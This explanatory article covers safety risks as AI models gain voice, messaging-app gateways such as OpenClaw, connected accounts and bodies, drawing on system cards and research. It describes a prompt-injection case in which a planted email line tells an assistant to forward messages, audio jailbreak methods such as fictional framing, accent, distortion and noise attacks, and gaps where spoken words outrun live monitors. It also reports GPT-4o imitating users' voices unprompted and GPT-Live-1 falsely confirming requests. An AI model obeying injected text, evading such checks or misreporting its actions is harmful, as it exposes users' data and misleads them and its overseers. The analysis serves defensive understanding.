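# Safety when AI models gain a voice, a body and access to outside platforms

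## What is a sealed chat interface, and how do models leave it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people first used one through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in November 2022 as a web page where a person typed a question and an answer appeared underneath. Many of the safeguards now in use were developed around that page. Since then, the same kind of model has gained a voice, telephone numbers, a presence in WhatsApp and Slack, access to people's email and, in some places, control of a robot. Each addition changes who can reach the model and how far its output travels, even when the model itself stays the same.

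The original arrangement is a *sealed interface*, a text chat run by the model's *provider*, the company that makes or serves the model. Its safety rests on five guarantees, which are easy to overlook because most of them came with the web page and didn't have to be built.

A sealed chat has one account holder, and the provider can warn that person or restrict or close the account, even if it doesn't know their real name. The input and output are both text, so a text filter covers the whole exchange. The provider can screen the question before the model receives it and the answer before the user does. Only the user reads the reply, so a false or offensive answer reaches one person, who knows that a machine wrote it. The model's output also has no effect outside the chat until a person acts on it. If a model writes a command that would wipe a disk, for example, someone still has to run it.

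In practice, chat interfaces were never completely sealed, because people share passwords, paste in documents that strangers wrote and post screenshots of the replies. The guarantees describe what the design provides when people use it as intended, which is enough for a baseline to compare later products against.

### Three ways out

A model can leave the sealed interface through speech, through outside channels and connected accounts, or through a body. A *channel* is any route for messages to or from a model, such as a messaging app, a phone line, an email account, or a webhook, which is an automatic message one program sends another when an event occurs. A connected account is one the user has let the model access, such as a Gmail inbox it can search. A body is a machine the model controls through sensors and motors; engineers call this *embodiment*.

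| Guarantee | Speech | Outside channels and connected accounts | A body |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known account holder | Weakened: anyone within earshot can talk to the model, and so can any caller on an open phone line | Lost once other people can message the model or write something that it reads | Weakened: bystanders come within range of the sensors |
| Text in, text out | Lost | Mostly kept, though images, files and voice notes arrive too | Lost: camera images in, movement out |
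| Only the account holder reads the reply | Weakened: others may overhear | Lost in group chats, and whenever the model writes to third parties | Lost: movement affects whoever is nearby |
| The provider can check both sides | Weakened: checks must keep pace with live sound | Weakened: the provider may see the model's text without knowing who sent the message or what happened next | Weakened: a text filter does not cover movement |
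| Nothing happens until a human acts | Kept, unless the model also has tools | Lost once the model can send, buy, delete or run programs by itself | Lost |

The table gives the default, but a product's maker can keep a guarantee that the exit would otherwise remove. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some subscribers in the United States became able in late October 2026 to text their "dot", an always-on assistant with its own cloud computer, through their phone's ordinary messaging app. The conversation has left OpenAI's own app, and another company, Linq, now carries the messages. But the dot can exchange texts only with the subscriber, so it still serves a single account holder and its replies are still private.

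A product can also combine these exits. On 23 September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT's newest voice mode to plugins and users' connected apps. From that date a spoken sentence could set off work in someone's accounts, so the "kept" in the speech column no longer described that product.

### From the text box to the inbox

Chatbots on public platforms are older than ChatGPT. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a bot that chatted with anyone on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day, after users had coaxed it into posting racist messages. The episode was embarrassing, but Tay could only post messages and had no access to anyone's inbox or files.

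ChatGPT became capable of fluent spoken conversation in 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-4o model and then rolled out a voice mode that users could interrupt mid-sentence. The voice mode's successor, GPT-Live, followed in July 2026 and is *full-duplex*, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. In the version OpenAI (2026) sells to developers, a second model can handle reasoning and tools while the conversation continues.

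As models gained a voice, they also gained more access to users' accounts. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, often with memory of earlier work. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reported that ChatGPT agent had two web browsers, a terminal for running commands and connectors to services such as Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub, and that it asked permission before any action with consequences. The following month, connectors became available in ordinary conversations. Windows Report's *OpenAI Integrates Gmail, Google Calendar & Google Contacts Into ChatGPT* explained that once a user had enabled them, ChatGPT could draw on relevant emails and calendar events without the user selecting them each time.

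In these products a person usually still started the exchange. The bigger change in 2026 was that someone else's message could start it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a research preview feature called "channels" that pushes outside events into a session already running on the user's computer. The event may be a text from the user's own phone over Telegram, Discord or iMessage, or an automatic alert that a software build has failed. On 25 August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a chosen Slack channel or when a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. Whoever sends the email therefore decides when the model runs and supplies part of what it reads, although steps that need approval pause until the user reviews them.

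Other products followed within weeks. Anthropic's Claude Duet, a background agent, checks connected apps every few hours and supports more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, according to Business Today's launch report, *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. It needs approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file. In November, OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino edition of its product log, announced agents that some American businesses can publish to answer customers' questions. OpenAI introduced these agents, which any customer can question, within two weeks of the dot, which only its subscriber can text, so models outside the text box can still differ in who gets to talk to them.

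### OpenClaw

A *gateway* is software that passes messages between outside channels and a model, and connects the model to tools. The best-known gateway of 2026, OpenClaw, is a free, open-source program that people install on their own computer or a rented server. It did not come from a model provider and has no model of its own. The user supplies access to Claude, one of OpenAI's models or a model running on local hardware, then talks to the model through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord or another app.

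Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began OpenClaw as a weekend project. Its name kept changing, which makes early coverage confusing. Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence from the project's version history: Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS from 3 December, Clawdbot from early January 2026, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January. Anthropic had objected to the resemblance between "Clawd" and "Claude". Willison also found that within four weeks the project's subtitle had changed from "WhatsApp Relay" to "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents" and then to "Personal AI Assistant". When Steinberger introduced the project as OpenClaw, it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, roughly the site's equivalent of bookmarks, and had drawn two million visitors in a week. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project passed to a foundation.

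People wanted OpenClaw largely because it was accessible. Earlier agent frameworks required users to write code, whereas anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026). Installing it was harder, and Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish journalist's look back after a year, recalls a considerable struggle with the command line. But once the program was running, users talked to it in an app they already knew. The software was free, though the model behind it usually wasn't, and even an old Android phone could host it.

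The benefits were real, at least for enthusiasts. Krebs on Security (2026) relayed testimonials collected by a security firm. They described developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, and engineers whose agents fixed failing tests while they were away from their desks. KrauseFx, in *OpenClaw my automation setup*, saw little point in having the agent book flights but found it useful for comparing prices across dates. He set out to build a travel assistant that would act without waiting for a request. Satisfied users are more likely to give testimonials, and the user comments in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) are more mixed. One person's weekends "came back" only after they paid someone else to host the program, and another complained about getting a Telegram message after every run, even when there was nothing to report.

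Krebs on Security also observed that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. For example, it needs access to an inbox to sort it. The permissions that make the product useful therefore also remove the last guarantee in the table.

### One message, from phone to tool and back

Suppose someone asks their OpenClaw agent over WhatsApp to check whether the clinic has confirmed Thursday's appointment and, if so, add it to the calendar. The sender is the agent's *owner*, the person or organisation that set it up and may change or revoke its permissions.

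WhatsApp delivers the message to an adapter, a small module in the gateway that handles only that app. Every supported app has its own adapter. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that each adapter converts what it receives into a common format, so the part of the system that does the reasoning works the same way whichever app the message came through. The converted message contains the sender, the text, any attachments and some details of the channel. If the owner had recorded a voice note, the gateway would have transcribed it first, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. WhatsApp was designed for conversations between people, and *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, describes the decision to control a machine through such apps as having profound consequences for security.

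Next, the gateway decides whether to accept the sender. A *non-owner* is anyone who can interact with the agent without having authority over it, such as a colleague in a shared Slack channel, a customer, or a stranger who has found the number. But OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that, in practice, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner has delegated to it. For example, the software does not stop a colleague who may ask about the calendar from changing it unless the owner configures that limit.

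The gateway then assigns the accepted message to a session, the stored record of one continuing conversation. Direct messages join the agent's main session by default, and each group chat gets its own session. According to OpenClaw's *Messages* documentation, a message that arrives while the agent is busy normally goes into the work in progress, so a second text can redirect a task partway through. The gateway may briefly delay messages to bundle those sent in quick succession, but commands such as "stop" skip this delay.

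The gateway then assembles one long text for the model to read, containing standing instructions, a list of available skills, background files, the conversation so far and the new message. In a group chat, a label with the sender's name precedes the message, and the gateway marks quoted or forwarded material as untrusted. These labels are also text, so they give the model some information about where the words came from but do not force it to act accordingly.

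The gateway sends the whole package to the provider. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a search of the owner's email for the clinic's name, because it cannot open an inbox itself. The gateway runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. It might next request a new calendar entry. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. It can also be used to run commands on the owner's computer or operate a web browser.

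The search returns the clinic's email, which is meant as information, but the model receives it in the same stream as the owner's request. If someone has added a line telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten messages to another address, the model may comply. This is *prompt injection*, text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker never has to message the agent, so checking the sender on WhatsApp doesn't stop the attack. In the post that gave OpenClaw its name, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry and recommended strong models and careful configuration.

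Finally, the gateway cuts the answer to a length that WhatsApp accepts and sends it. The transcript stays on the machine that hosts the gateway. The model's provider has handled the text going into and out of the model, but the search, the calendar entry and the delivery all happened elsewhere. If the owner runs a model locally, no outside provider sees anything. The project's maintainers don't either, because OpenClaw by default sends them nothing beyond a version check. Even an owner at the keyboard may not see the whole exchange there. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code answers through one of its channels, the terminal shows the incoming message and a confirmation that a reply was sent, but the text of the reply appears only in the other app.

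## How does a model speak, and do safeguards built for text still work?

When an OpenClaw owner sends a voice note, the model reads only a transcript. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked much the same way. OpenAI has since moved to models that process the audio directly, first one turn at a time and now continuously. Each change made conversation feel more natural and removed a point where a text filter could have stopped something.

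### A chain of three models

The oldest design, a *cascade*, runs three models one after another. A speech-to-text model transcribes what the person said, an ordinary text chatbot reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model turns the reply into sound.

That makes a cascade easy to supervise. One filter can check the transcript before the language model reads it, and another can check the finished reply before the last model turns it into speech. Because both filters get complete text, tools written for typed chat work unchanged, and the caller hears none of a rejected answer.

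The filters miss whatever the transcript leaves out. A question about alcohol reads the same whether a ten-year-old or an adult asks it, and "I'm fine" reads the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. If the first model transcribes a word incorrectly, the language model and both filters work from the same mistake.

OpenAI moved away from the chain of models because, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the chain lost information between models and gave slow, stilted answers. Developers also complained that they had to coordinate the stages themselves whenever a caller interrupted or changed direction. One company that holds phone conversations with patients, quoted in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), removed 23,000 lines of code when it replaced its chain with a single speech model. But each handoff in a chain is also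 a convenient place for a check, and developers who remove the handoff have to put the check somewhere else.

### One speech model that takes turns

ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI began to roll out in 2024, used a single model that took in audio and produced audio. When the user fell silent, the system treated the turn as over and let the model answer. The model could speak without first producing a written reply, so a provider that wanted to keep its text filters had to separately transcribe both sides of the conversation and check the transcripts.

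Taking turns still helps a filter check the user's request, because the request is complete before the answer begins and the filter can in principle judge all of it. But OpenAI acknowledges that a short pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn, in which case the filter would judge only part of the request. The answer is harder to check because the user can hear its opening words while the model is still producing the rest.

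A transcript also doesn't record the voice that speaks the words. The best-known example of why this matters is in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). A *system card* is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. During testing, GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, on rare occasions began imitating the user's voice without being asked. The words could be harmless, in which case a filter reading the transcript would have found nothing to block.

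OpenAI dealt with this by restricting the model to a few preset voices, made with voice actors, and training it to keep to them. It also added a classifier, a small separate model that compared the outgoing sound with the chosen voice during the conversation and blocked the output if the two didn't match.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, a *recall* of 1.0. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. So roughly one alarm in 20 to 25 cut off a conversation in which nothing had gone wrong. That is a minor drawback for a classifier that caught every case in the test set, though users may produce sounds that OpenAI's testers did not. Deliberate voice cloning is a separate problem that belongs with the risks to listeners.

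### A model that listens while it speaks

GPT-Live is the full-duplex successor to Advanced Voice Mode. It decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, without waiting for a turn to end.

In a live voice conversation, a filter has no clear point at which the request is complete. A caller can begin with an innocent question and add the clause that changes its meaning while the model is already answering. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that a fragment of transcript is not a complete user turn and that transcripts may contain mistakes. The guide describes one transcript for the user and one for the assistant, with no separate record for a second person in the room. If a child interrupts a parent's conversation, a filter that reads only the text may be unable to tell that the speaker has changed.

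OpenAI calls GPT-Live's handover of harder questions to a stronger text model *delegation*. Suppose a caller asks a clinic's phone agent to move an appointment from Friday to Thursday:

1. The voice model hears the request and can go on talking while it hands the task over.
2. The clinic's own software checks whether this caller may change the booking and whether the caller needs to confirm.
3. The text model requests the change, and the booking system carries it out or refuses.
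4. The result returns to the voice model, which tells the caller.

The handoff restores some of the cascade's advantages, because the task and the result both exist as text. A developer can send the text model's answer straight back to the voice model, or pass it first through their own software, which can correct it, remove private details or discard it. The second option takes more work to build but lets the developer check the answer before the voice model receives it.

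The checkpoint still has gaps. Anything the voice model answers by itself never passes through it. The caller also may not hear the exact text that the developer approved, because OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase the results it receives for reading aloud. Paraphrasing is usually harmless, but in a legal disclosure or a dose of medicine, one changed word can change the meaning. When the wording must be exact, OpenAI points developers to playback that their own software controls.

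What a voice agent says may also not match what it does. OpenAI notes that interrupting the spoken conversation leaves the delegated work running, so a caller who says "no, wait" may silence the voice without stopping a change to a booking, which the developer has to cancel separately. Some developers also found that GPT-Live-1 confirmed a request aloud without ever passing it to the text model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, a Spanish-language report from November 2026. A text chat can also falsely confirm a request, but it leaves a written message that the user can go back to.

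Delegation also determines which model's safety training applies. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that delegated work reflects the training of whichever model does it. In ChatGPT, that model was GPT-5.5 at launch. Since 10 September, developers have been able to pair GPT-Live-1 with a model from another company, and they can learn little from OpenAI's July test results about how that combination behaves.

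### What a late check lets through

At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a model says two or three words each second, so a check that reports one second late lets that many through. Those few words can be enough to cause harm. If a caller asks about taking two medicines together, the model can wrongly answer "Yes, that's safe" before the check reports.

A checker often needs more than a second because it needs the whole sentence. A ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say. If the checker waits for the end and then runs for one second, its result arrives after five seconds, when the caller has heard all ten words and the start of the next sentence. A faster checker would save at most one of those five seconds.

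The alternative is to hold the audio back until the check is done. With the same numbers, and audio arriving at speaking pace, the caller would wait about five seconds for the first word. Someone reading a screen will tolerate that delay, but on the telephone it sounds like a dropped call. Text chats usually show an answer as the model writes it, so they can also reveal a bad sentence before a filter reacts. But a provider can hold back an entire written reply until it has been checked without spoiling the product.

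OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes both options for developers and recommends the faster one for most applications. There, the developer's server collects fragments of transcript as they arrive and sends them to a small, quick model, which checks them while the conversation continues. If that model flags a problem, the server blocks any related action and instructs the voice model to stop and refuse. OpenAI says a correction cannot take back audio that the caller has already heard.

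Stopping the voice model does not guarantee silence either. Sound may already be queued in the caller's app or in the phone system, so the developer has to mute the output and clear the queue. A confirmation from OpenAI's server means roughly that the instruction has reached the model, but the caller may still hear sound. Muting the caller's microphone, an easy mistake in an emergency, does not affect what the model is saying.

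The slower option is stricter. The developer's software stores the model's speech, looks for pauses that divide it into segments, and plays a segment only after its transcript has passed the check. If the transcript is missing or the check takes too long, it discards the segment and plays a safe fallback. Two difficulties remain:

- A pause can fall in the middle of an answer, so the software may approve a harmless first half before the second half exists.
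- Discarded speech stays in the model's record of the conversation. The model may carry on as if the caller had heard it, and OpenAI tells developers to test what happens next.

Actions are much easier to control than words. A payment or a changed booking can wait a few seconds while the conversation goes on. OpenAI advises blocking any action that needs approval until its checks pass, and keeping it blocked if a check fails or times out. This safeguard, built for text, works almost unchanged in speech. A developer who can allow only a little delay should therefore use it to check actions, and should avoid designs in which a few spoken words can do serious harm by themselves.

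In ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the live checks itself. According to OpenAI, the system checks both the user's speech and the model's. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can redirect the answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. Monitors for dangerous biology and chemistry can also end a call, or make the service worse for someone who keeps trying. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted the crisis support it already offered in text.

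OpenAI designed these integrations to be "on par" with its safeguards for text, but it gives no measurements that would show whether they are. The GPT-Live card identifies the interventions but doesn't report how often the live checks catch unsafe speech, how many words typically get through before they act, or how often they interrupt an innocent conversation. The GPT-4o card did give precision and recall for its voice classifier.

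### How GPT-Live scored

OpenAI published safety scores for the models' own behaviour, comparing GPT-Live-1 with the latest version of Advanced Voice Mode on two new sets of prompts, one drawn from real use and one created for the test. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. OpenAI deliberately made both sets difficult, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

| Category | Real use: Advanced Voice Mode | Real use: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
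|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not reported | not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

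The largest gain on the real-use set was for illicit behaviour. If the scores are simple pass rates, failures in that category fell from about 26 in every 100 prompts to 3. The smaller model that free users received improved more, with its score in the same category rising from 0.60 to 0.94.

By contrast, the score for emotional reliance, meaning answers that encourage a user to depend on the model, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the real-use set, while the smaller model's score stayed at 0.78. OpenAI reports that the fall was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but a six-point gap can fall short of the usual standard of significance only if the category held a few hundred at most. A test that small could easily have missed a real decline of that size.

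OpenAI built the set of real-use prompts around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal responses. This selection favours GPT-Live-1 and may explain some of its gain on illicit behaviour. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 had the same advantage and still didn't improve, which makes that result a little more worrying.

Scores are higher on the synthetic set because it tests something different. OpenAI generated those prompts from its safety policies to target particular rules and rare cases, then converted them into speech. They tend to be clear tests of a known rule. Real users' requests are more ambiguous and follow longer conversations, and users sometimes keep pushing after a refusal. OpenAI cautions that a strong synthetic score may not carry over to real use. Such a gap is plausible for emotional reliance, since dependence usually builds up over many exchanges and a prompt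 written to test one rule may not capture it.

OpenAI's two test sets may not have played a real person's voice to the model. The real-use prompts came from recordings that users had agreed to share, and OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated that response. If the model received the transcripts instead of the audio, this test left out tone, hesitation and every other quality that distinguishes speech from text. The synthetic set did use audio as input, but the speech was artificial. The card's account is short, and OpenAI may have used the transcripts only to remove personal details or to help with grading. Whether the model received the original audio matters because OpenAI presents these tests as native to voice.

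Human testers filled some of the gaps. Internal and external *red-teamers*, people who try to make a system misbehave, worked in several languages with the system-level safeguards switched off, to test the model's training alone. They began before the model had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. They tried child-like voices, impersonation, requests to identify a speaker, scams and distorted audio. The model complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation from the start, but needed more work on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust but did not publish success rates. Emotional reliance still had the lowest real-use score for both GPT-Live models.

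The next release, GPT-Live-1.1, scored lower in that category again. It became the voice of ChatGPT for paying subscribers on 15 October 2026, and a lighter version called Quip replaced the smaller model for free users. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Russian-language news report, states that the new models mostly matched their predecessors in OpenAI's tests but scored lower in four areas: sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI said it would investigate the causes and try to improve the results in later releases. The fall in July might have been chance, but two falls in a row in the same category are less likely to be.

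Developers received GPT-Live-1.1 on 19 November. Diario TI, relaying an analysis by the technology site i-SCOOP, reports that the developer version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, while the ChatGPT version scored significantly lower in four. The two products share a model name, so the most likely explanations are differences in the set-up around the model or in the tests. A good score for one version is weak evidence about the other, so anyone assessing a phone line built on GPT-Live-1.1 needs the developer version's results.

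### Do refusals learned in text hold for spoken requests?

A cascade inherits the refusals of its text model, apart from errors in transcription. A model that takes in sound directly has a harder task, because it must recognise a dangerous request in a form its text training never included.

OpenAI tested this for GPT-4o by converting its written safety tests into speech. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the written cases and 93% of the spoken ones, and it was about equally willing to answer harmless questions in both. The refusals therefore largely carried over, at least for clear artificial speech. Advanced Voice Mode scored much lower on synthetic prompts in 2026, but this does not contradict the earlier result, because OpenAI chose those prompts for their difficulty and did not publish a typed version of the same test. The lower scores show that a voice model can pass an easy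 test converted from text and still often fail on hard spoken requests. GPT-Live's jump from 0.63 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour suggests that better training can close much of that gap when the request is clear.

Open models, whose files anyone can download, have done much worse. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu, Shareghi and colleagues, 2024) tested five audio models on harmful questions in both spoken and written form. The open models gave harmful answers to about 69% of the spoken questions on average. These 2024 results are a poor guide to the best current models, but they show how unsafe a speech model could be when its makers had paid little attention to safety in audio.

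One reason may be how developers build such models. They often start with a text model already trained to refuse harmful requests, attach a component that converts sound into a form the model can process, and then train the combination on recordings. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training can weaken a text model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Their experiments did not involve speech, but adding audio input to a text model requires a good deal of further training, so a developer would be wise to repeat the safety tests afterwards instead of relying on the original model's results.

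Accent and language also affect how well safeguards work. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr combined harmful requests in various languages and accents with acoustic distortion. In the worst case, distortion raised the rate of harmful answers by 57 percentage points. Safety training and testing concentrate on clear speech in major languages, and a provider that reports only one overall score can hide a serious weakness with other speech. This weakness could also harm well-meaning users if a model fails to recognise a request for help in an accent it handles poorly.

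Some successful attacks on voice products don't depend on sound. Shen, Wu, Backes and colleagues (2024) found in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* that reading forbidden questions aloud to ChatGPT's voice mode worked about 3% of the time. Wrapping the questions in a fictional story raised the success rate to about 78%. The study appeared in May 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o's direct speech mode, so the researchers were probably testing the older cascade. If so, the weakness was in the text model, and speech was just another way to reach it.

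Some defences built for audio appear, on paper, to take little extra work. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add barely audible noise to a recording, which succeeded every time in some tests. Their defence adjusts the model's internal calculations while it is answering. It blocked up to 99% of the attacks with very little loss of usefulness, and it required no retraining. A company running an open model could use this defence, but a business renting GPT-Live by the minute could not, because it requires access to the inside of the model. That business can check transcripts, delay playback and block actions, but it has to rely on OpenAI for any defence inside the model.

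## What risks does a realistic voice create for the people who hear it?

Some of the risk in speech comes from the sound of the voice and from who hears it, which a transcript filter doesn't check because it only checks words. Users have chosen to talk to a model and know that it is one, but people who answer a phone call or happen to be near someone's device haven't agreed to anything. The main worry for users is emotional dependence on the model. For people who receive calls it is fraud, and for bystanders it is being recorded.

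### Why people respond to a voice as a person

OpenAI built GPT-Live to make listening sounds such as "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user talks. Between people, these sounds show that the listener is paying attention. GPT-Live also replies quickly and waits when the user stops to think, and developers can set its tone and pace through written instructions. These features make conversation more comfortable and reproduce cues that people normally get only from each other.

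*Disclosure By Design* (2026), a paper on how AI models reveal what they are, cites decades of research in which people attributed personalities even to low-quality synthetic voices and were polite to them. It also cites evidence that speech gives a stronger impression of personhood than text, even when users know the system is artificial. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may therefore not fully remove that impression.

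The effect has limits. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with about 2,400 chatbot users. Those who used the most humanlike version rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than those who used the least humanlike one, but they didn't rate it significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. People can apparently enjoy a chatbot's company without being mistaken about what it is. Finding out whether that company changes the rest of their lives requires a trial that follows people over time.

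### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use the person struggles to control.

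The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text did, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of either the mode or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse, whichever mode and type of conversation they had.

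The researchers assigned the mode at random, so the comparison between voice and text is fair, but they did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. The trial therefore cannot show whether extra use made people lonelier or lonely people used the chatbot more.

Five minutes a day is also light use, and the trial took place before GPT-Live existed. It is good evidence that moving an ordinary user from typing to talking changes little within a month, but weak evidence about someone who talks for hours to a model that murmurs while they speak. OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), came closer to such people by tracking about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months and surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. Very high use was correlated with signs of dependence, though again either could have caused the other.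 By OpenAI's count, more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, so even a problem affecting one in a hundred would reach more than 1.5 million people.

### Do newer studies agree?

Two trials found no clear social benefit from companion chatbots, although both tested text rather than voice. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-year university students. Each day for two weeks, they texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. The chatbot eased low mood, but only texting another student made people less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika, a companion app, with playing word games, and found no significant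 difference in people's social health.

Participants in the MIT trial changed more in their preferences than in their loneliness. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whom the trial's 981 participants would rather talk to about personal matters. Over the month, their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations had turned personal. In two further experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a five-minute typed conversation with a human or an AI. Those assigned to the AI became more willing to choose one again, even if they had asked for a human.

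A month may be too short for such a shift to affect anyone's friendships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But participants chose for themselves whether to use the service, so those whose social lives were already shrinking may have been more likely to keep using it.

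People form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but studies so far have not demonstrated true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to a review of 12 studies described in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). The most defensible concern is that personal conversations with an AI gradually become a habit, with each making the next more likely. A pleasant voice could strengthen that habit, but none of this research tested a full-duplex model. OpenAI says it is monitoring emotional reliance on GPT-Live over the longer term, which is sensible because the model scored lowest in this area on real users' prompts.

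### The case for voice

For some people, speech is the only practical way to use a model. Someone who is blind, has a severe tremor or reads with difficulty may find a text box hard to use. A person who has no smartphone and has never opened an account can also reach a model by phone.

Full-duplex models should help people who need time to speak. The language-teaching company Speak told OpenAI that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier systems. Fewer interruptions would plausibly also help someone who stammers or is recovering from a stroke. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the model has a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages, so it works less well for some of the people who would gain most from speech.

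Researchers have also tested whether voice assistants reduce loneliness in older people, with encouraging but limited results. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a study of 34 people over 50 who lived alone and received an Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among those whose device had a screen. One man used his to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time, so some of the benefit probably came from talking to her. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* cites a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI speaker were less lonely after two months.

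*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials, with 190 participants in total, and found no significant reduction in loneliness. The estimate suggested a benefit, but its margin of error ran from a very large benefit to a large harm, so it is too imprecise to count as evidence for or against voice assistants.

### Can listeners tell?

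A fraudster can *clone* a particular person's voice, which means using a short recording to generate new speech that imitates it. They can also use a stock synthetic voice and claim to be calling from a bank or a tax office. A stock voice is often enough, because few people know what their bank's staff sound like, though cloning gets more attention.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of voice cloning. 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether both came from the same speaker. The voices belonged to 100 public figures in the United States.

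| What listeners compared | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of somebody else | 27% |

Listeners judged a clone to be the same speaker only ten percentage points less often than a genuine second recording. The test was also stricter than a phone call would be, because listeners had heard the real voice seconds earlier and knew they were there to compare. On a real call, the caller can blame a bad line or distress for anything that sounds odd. But in 78% of the judgments the listener had not correctly identified the speaker, and people are better at matching voices they know. These figures therefore don't show how often a clone would fool a parent or a spouse.

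Tang and Groh also point to a risk for people whose voices are cloned. Some banks use a customer's voice as a password. They argue that software trained only to match recordings to speakers would probably accept a clone, even one that a human listener would reject.

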